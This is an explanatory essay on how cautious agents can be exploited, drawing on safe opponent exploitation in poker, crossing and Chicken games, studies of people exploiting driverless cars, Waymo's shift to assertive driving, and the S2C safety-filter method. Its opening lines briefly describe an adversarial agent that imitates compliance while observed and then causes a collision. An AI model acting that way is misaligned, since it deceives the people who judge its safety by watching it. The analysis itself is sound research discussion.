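Observing another agent for longer helps only if the observations include situations in which an agent imitating compliance would behave differently from a compliant one. A vehicle that only aims to save time loses some each time it yields, so a long imitation may lose it more time than it gains. But an adversary that aims to cause one serious collision can yield a hundred times first, because yielding need not get in the way of that aim.

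### Risking only what the agent has won

Poker players face the same problem, because an opponent may play badly for a while to set a trap. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent the value of the game, but may earn much less than the best reply to a weak opponent. An agent that exploits an apparent weakness can earn more, but risks losing if the opponent is only pretending to be weak.

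*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) works out the trade-off between exploiting a belief about an opponent and staying safe if that belief is wrong. In its matching pennies example, the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the agent plays the best reply to its belief with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Compared with the best reply to the opponent's true strategy, it earns up to $1-\lambda$ less if the belief is right and up to $1+\lambda$ less if it is wrong. No strategy can improve one figure without worsening the other.

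In some games, an agent can exploit its opponent without putting the value of the game at risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed how, after earlier conjecturing that it was impossible. As Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, the agent keeps an account $k$ of the "gifts" that the opponent has given it by making mistakes:

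$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,\tau_t)-v .$$

Here $v$ is the value of the game and $u(\sigma_t,\tau_t)$ is the agent's expected payoff in round $t$ against the most damaging strategy that fits the opponent's observed play. A strategy's *exploitability* is $v$ minus its payoff against its most damaging opponent. In the simplest version, the agent plays its best reply to the suspected weakness only when that reply's exploitability is at most $k$, and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy.

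For example, suppose the opponent in matching pennies has a third move, conceding, which gives the agent 1. If the opponent concedes once, the agent has 1 in its account. If the agent thinks the opponent favours heads, it can now show heads for one round instead of flipping a coin. If this is a trap, the agent loses 1 and is back where it started. Without the third move, there would be no gifts, because choosing by a fair coin flip earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does.

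This method requires an exact equilibrium, which is rarely available for large games. Jeary and Turrini start from an approximate equilibrium and replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of its strategy, so the agent is guaranteed less. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* covers games that are not zero-sum. In their method, the agent weighs its confidence in a prediction against a guaranteed minimum payoff.

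Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a fixed budget for expected loss per hand instead of an account. Their program designs a strategy to exploit the opponent's suspected weaknesses, then computes the most any opponent could win against it. The program plays the strategy only if that loss is within the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, it gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for enough evidence to exploit the opponent fully. A simpler mixture based on the same evidence exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6.

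The program stayed within its budget in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang checked across three small games. However, the check has to search the whole game, which is impossible for full-sized poker. The budget also resets with each hand, so the total expected loss can keep growing.

An agent can use chips won through an opponent's mistake to offset a later loss, but it can't offset physical harm this way. A thousand safe crossings don't make up for running someone over. A constraint at every state prevents safe crossings from offsetting later crashes, which a limit on average collisions would allow.

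### Guarantees that survive a wrong belief

Li and Huang's guarantee holds even if the belief is wrong, because the check on each strategy does not use the belief. Similarly, a robot's planner can use any prediction if a safety filter guards against everything the other agent can physically do. If the prediction is wrong, the filter intervenes more often and the trip takes longer, but the worst-case guarantee still holds.

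Guarantees that use a belief to decide what is safe do not hold if the belief is wrong. If the first vehicle always goes because it believes $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the true figure is 0.5, it collides in half of its crossings. Tian and colleagues' filter returns to worst-case caution when the driver behaves unexpectedly, but this helps only if the car is still inside the worst-case safe set then.

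An agent can sometimes wait until it has seen enough to act safely without relying on a belief about what another agent will do. Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to stop, so it can watch the other vehicle until it is 10 metres from the crossing. From there, it needs 2 seconds to travel the 20 metres that take it clear of the crossing. A vehicle that accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² travels 6 metres in that time, so if the other vehicle is standing still more than 6 metres short of the crossing, it cannot arrive in time, whatever it intends. If it is standing only 2 metres short, it could arrive in time, so the car has to brake or trust it to stay still.

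## Can others profit from an agent's caution?

A driver who waits 2 metres short of the same crossing every morning may notice that the approaching car brakes whenever a collision is possible. The driver can then become an exploitative agent, pulling out in front of the car to save a few seconds without being hit.

In the crossing game, the first vehicle's best worst-case policy is to go 10% of the time. A partner that always goes then earns an average of $3\times0.9=2.7$, whereas it would earn 1 by yielding to a vehicle that always went. The two collide in 10% of crossings, exactly the permitted rate, so the partner exploits the first vehicle's caution without breaking any constraint.

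The first vehicle's guarantees also hold. It is guaranteed a reward of at least 0.3, and it earns 0.9 with this partner. It loses only relative to other arrangements, such as taking turns, which would give each vehicle an average of 2. Resisting within its limit doesn't help, because its reward against a partner that always goes is $1-p$. It does best by never going, which earns it 1 and the exploiter 3.

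Other vehicles have a reason to copy the exploiter. If every vehicle follows the worst-case policy, each earns 0.36 per crossing, while a single vehicle that always goes earns 2.7 from the same partners. Suppose vehicles meet at random and switch to whichever of the two policies earns more. Always going earns more until 72% of vehicles do it, and by then 56% of crossings end in a collision. The cautious vehicles still stay within their collision limit, colliding in 7.5% of their crossings, but the exploiters collide in 75% of theirs. An exploiter can stay within the limit only while everyone it meets is cautious. Real drivers would probably stop switching to always going sooner, because they mind a crash far more than a standoff.

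### Caution as a commitment

The conflict at the crossing resembles Chicken, the game with two drivers and a one-lane bridge. Chicken has two equilibria without randomization, and in each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. A driver can determine which equilibrium occurs by making a commitment, but only if the other driver sees it in time. If one driver pulls off the steering wheel and holds it out of the window, the other can only choose between losing 1 by swerving and losing 10 in a crash.

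A car known to brake for anything in its way has made the opposite commitment. In the crossing game, a partner that cares only about its reward does better to go if the first vehicle goes less than 75% of the time. To make this partner yield, the first vehicle would have to go more than 75% of the time, but the worst-case limit is 10%. If it went that often and the partner turned out to be hostile, or the partner's brakes failed, they would collide in more than 75% of crossings.

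*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used game theory to analyse the same conflict between driverless cars and pedestrians. According to a summary by UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, driverless cars avoid risk by design, so pedestrians will be able to step out in front of them "with impunity". Millard-Ball thought this might encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but would also slow the cars down in cities and might make people reluctant to adopt them.

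These predictions come from a model, and The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that they depend on pedestrians recognizing a driverless car. Suppose driverless cars always stop, human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 100, and a pedestrian will step out only if the chance of the car not stopping is below 1 in 10,000. A pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart will wait until 99% of the traffic is driverless, but one who can will step out in front of the first driverless car in the city.

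### Robots that freeze

Cautious machines can get stuck even when nobody means to exploit them. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied robots that move through crowds of people whose paths are uncertain. In the *freezing robot problem*, the surroundings become so complex that the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can get stuck in a crowd even when it knows each person's path perfectly, if it has no model of how people cooperate with it. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because the robot has to keep clear of every place where a person might go, but better predictions alone are not enough. Suppose people stream past a doorway 0.8 metres apart and the robot needs a gap of 1 metre. A perfect forecast of how they would walk if the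 robot stayed put contains no gap wide enough. A gap opens only if somebody slows down for the robot, as people do for each other all the time.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues modeled people and the robot as jointly avoiding each other, so the robot can move forward expecting others to make room. This helps the robot through a cooperative crowd, but it replaces a worst-case guarantee with an assumption about how people behave. If people learn that the robot stops whenever they don't make room, they have less reason to make room, and the assumption becomes less accurate.

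### Do people take advantage of cautious machines?

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game about a one-lane bridge. A participant drove one car and a program drove the other. Whichever car started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the program's car followed the rules but backed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it out of turn.

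About 15% of participants never took advantage of this. The other 16 people in the control group all did so more than once in 20 rounds, and tended to do it at every opportunity once they discovered it worked. They knew they were taking advantage, since 91% of the control group called the car's driving fair but only 32% said the same of their own.

The experiment shows that people will exploit a cautious machine for a few cents when nobody can get hurt. It does not show whether they would treat an equally submissive person any better, because it did not test one. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison with a trust game. The first player can take a safe 30 points for each side or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player.

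In the United States, 75% of second players repaid the trust of a human, but only 34% repaid that of an AI agent. In Japan, the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among participants who had exploited an AI in this game or a Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese reported more guilt than the Americans, averaging 2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Designers therefore can't assume that if people in one country respect a policy, people in another will too. The stakes were again tiny, and each person played only once.

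Studies of traffic are less consistent. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes an experiment in which people crossed improperly in front of automated vehicles more often when those vehicles posed less risk than human drivers, which agrees with the analysis of Chicken. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* found that aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of automated vehicles than of human drivers, but found no significant effect across all drivers. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* reports a survey in which pedestrians were more careful around automated vehicles in all but one scenario. People who expect a machine to fail will keep away from it, so they may start to exploit it only after they learn how reliably it stops.

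### Robotaxis become more assertive

Waymo's driverless taxis are the most prominent test outside the laboratory. Passers-by can easily recognize them, and Waymo (2024) describes a roof display that shows pedestrians when the car is yielding to them.

Waymo has since made its cars less deferential. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) quotes David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirming that engineers had been testing more human-like driving so that passengers would arrive sooner. In December 2025, another director, Chris Ludwick, said that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports his explanation that overly passive cars cause disruption, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco's busy streets.

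These statements are good evidence of what the operator changed and why. Most reports of the results are anecdotes. Bindley describes two Waymos changing lanes together in a tunnel, another that began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front, and another that police stopped after an illegal U-turn. These stories don't show how often such driving happens, and people are more likely to remember a robotaxi that cuts in than one that waits.

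Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist, tried to cross in front of Waymos more than 20 times at one crosswalk, and they stopped for him about three times in ten. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* reports that he could make a car stop by darting into the road. If that is typical, a more assertive setting doesn't end exploitation, because the car still has to brake for somebody already in front of it. The pedestrian just has to step out more visibly, and at greater risk.

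*Rise of the machines*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often, which counts against the worry that cautious braking makes a car easy to hit from behind. But crash records don't measure how often people exploit that caution, because a driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi and makes it brake leaves no crash to record. To measure exploitation, researchers would have to count how often people push in front of driverless and ordinary cars at the same places, and repeat the count as people get used to driverless cars.

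Margines also said that more assertive driving had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. Either way, an assertive car needs to recognize when it must give way. In November 2026, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) described a Waymo that tried to drive past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Hogan attributes such incidents to unfamiliar situations and does not connect them with the assertive setting.

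### Training a robot inside its safety filter

An engineer can make a robot less exploitable without making it less safe if some of its caution is unnecessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Turning Safety into Competence* with Safety to Competence (S2C), a method for robots that compete physically.

The test is a touchdown game between two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If the robots collide, the one that was closing in faster counts as causing it. Every game has one winner and one loser, so the game is zero-sum.

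Training has two stages.

1. The algorithm trains a robust safety filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The task plays no part in this stage.
2. Two robots learn to win by playing each other with their filters switched on. In about a third of the simulated games, they face earlier versions of the policies.

The robot then competes with the same filter in place. Because the filter also intervenes during training, a policy can learn tactics that rarely trigger it. Feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training than with other methods.

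The theorem behind the method concerns *perfect* filters. Let $\Omega^i$ be robot $i$'s safe set. An action $a^i$ is safe in state $s$ if

$$P(\Omega^i\mid s,a^i,a^{-i})=1\quad\text{for every }a^{-i},$$

so the robot stays in its safe set whatever the opponent does. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. Wu and colleagues prove that if two policies form a Nash equilibrium in the game with perfect filters, the resulting behaviour is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players may use only safe policies.

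If one robot could do better by switching to another safe policy, it could make the same gain in the filtered game, because a perfect filter would not alter any of that policy's actions. The original pair of policies would then not have been an equilibrium in the filtered game. A perfect filter therefore adds no exploitability among opponents who also play safely.

### Opponents who take risks

The restriction to safe opponents matters because an opponent can win more often by playing unsafely. Suppose two robots play each other safely and each wins half of the games. One of them then learns to lunge for the line. It now wins 70% of the games and loses the rest by falling. The theorem does not rule this out, because the lunge is not a safe action.

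An opponent can also exploit the filter directly. Wu and colleagues define the safe set to exclude all collisions, including those for which the opponent would be blamed. If the opponent charges, the filter may therefore move the robot aside, even though the robot would have won the game by standing still and being hit.

The crossing game with collisions forbidden shows the same limit. Perfect filters permit only Yield, so both vehicles earn nothing. This is an equilibrium among safe policies because neither vehicle has another safe policy to switch to. A vehicle without a filter can go while the other yields, and earn 3.

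Real filters also make errors, and Wu and colleagues do not determine how much exploitability those errors add. The experiments therefore have to show how well the method works with a learned filter and against reckless opponents.

### Results of the touchdown games

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four other training methods. One ended a training episode at any violation, and another subtracted a penalty from the reward. The other two, Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method, limit expected violations. They also tested each resulting policy with S2C's filter added after training, which made eight rivals in all. Every method played 31,200 simulated games against the others.

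S2C won 76.5% of its games and got through 90.0% of them without a violation. The table gives the results for its rivals.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Safe games, no filter | Wins, filter added later | Safe games, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
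| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made every rival safer but hardly more competitive. These policies had not been trained with the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it had to correct. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter after training lowered the win rates of three of the four rivals. The win rate of the policy trained with early termination fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, and the policy became no safer. S2C won 77.5% of those games.

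Wu and colleagues measured exploitability as the net win rate of a policy's strongest opponent, which is the opponent's share of wins minus its share of losses. This was 0.11 for S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the rival methods. If no games are drawn, an opponent with a net win rate of 0.11 wins about 56% of its games, and one with 0.54 wins 77%.

The opponents included the four unfiltered policies, which do not restrict themselves to safe actions. The low figure for S2C is therefore evidence that it resists some reckless opponents, a case the theorem does not cover. But all the opponents came from the same set of nine methods, and none had trained to beat the finished S2C policy, so its true exploitability can only be higher than the measured one. S2C still needs to be tested against a newly trained adversary, like the one that defeated the gameplay filter in simulation.

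Wu and colleagues also ran S2C and each policy without a late filter on a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials as attacker and ten as defender.

| Method | Touchdowns when attacking | Safe when attacking | Held the line when defending | Safe when defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
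| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last row shows that a robot can have a perfect safety record and still be useless at its task. That robot broke no rule in ten trials as defender because it wandered across the field without challenging the person, who got past it every time.

S2C did best at the task in both roles, and the human's average top speed was highest against it. But ten trials are too few to show that it is better than early termination, which had only one or two fewer successes. A person also has good reason not to run into a robot, so we can learn little from these trials about opponents who would accept a crash.

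### What can a cautious agent do?

Less restrictive filters and training with the filter both remove caution that safety doesn't require. The touchdown game had plenty of such caution, but the crossing game has none. A vehicle there that goes 10% of the time is already going as often as it is allowed to, so a better filter cannot stop its partner from earning 2.7.

Signals can help if they change what the other agent expects. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) argued that its cars' consistent courtesy made them less uncertain for the people around them. Four years later, Margines argued that assertive driving made the cars more predictable. Both can be right, because in Chicken either commitment makes the other driver's best move clear, but a driver who commits to yielding gives the other the advantage, while one who commits to going keeps it. A roof display reading "I am yielding" makes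 a crossing safer for pedestrians but also shows an exploiter that the way is clear. A display reading "I am going" would deter only people who believed it, and anyone who knows that the car must brake for them can ignore it.

Penalties give exploiters a reason to stop even if they know that the car is cautious. In the other half of their bridge experiment, Cooper and colleagues used a *Stackelberg punishment*. The car picks the policy that is best for itself, given that the other driver will respond in their own interest, among those that hold the driver's earnings to at most $\theta$:

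$$\max_{\pi_A}\;V_A\big(\pi_A,M(\pi_A)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_B\big(\pi_A,M(\pi_A)\big)\le\theta .$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the earnings of the car and the driver, and $M(\pi_A)$ is the driver's best response. With $\theta$ at 2 cents, the car follows the rules except in the round after the driver pushes in, when it drives onto the bridge and blocks it for 18 seconds. In the simplified game that Cooper and colleagues used for the calculation, crossing first was worth about 12 cents and crossing second about 10. Pushing in therefore gained a driver about 2 cents and cost them at least 8 in the next round.

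Of the 31 participants in this group who pushed in at least once, 14 never did it again, compared with none of the 16 in the control group. The car also sounded its horn when a participant pushed in and throughout the penalty, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the penalty from that of the horn. In a survey afterwards, participants mostly attributed their change of behaviour to the penalty.

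The punishment works because the car can delay the other driver without hitting them. The crossing game has no such action. If the first vehicle goes at most 10% of the time, as the worst-case limit requires, a partner that always goes earns at least 2.7, so no threat within that limit can push its payoff lower. On a real bridge, the car would also need to be sure that the other driver would stop. Cooper and colleagues leave combining the punishment with built-in safety features to future work.

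Penalizing an agent in the next round also works only if the two agents meet again. A robotaxi rarely meets the same driver twice, although a fleet that shared its records might recognize a car that had pushed in before. The robotaxi's passengers, and everyone queueing behind it, would also have to sit through the 18 seconds.

The same calculation can lead the cautious car to exploit the driver. Without the cap on the driver's earnings, the car's best commitment in the bridge game is to take the bridge first every time, whoever has the right of way. People may not put up with that for long. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either a generous opponent or one that used a strategy for securing an unfair share. The extortionate strategies beat every human opponent but earned less than the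 generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully even though this reduced their own earnings.
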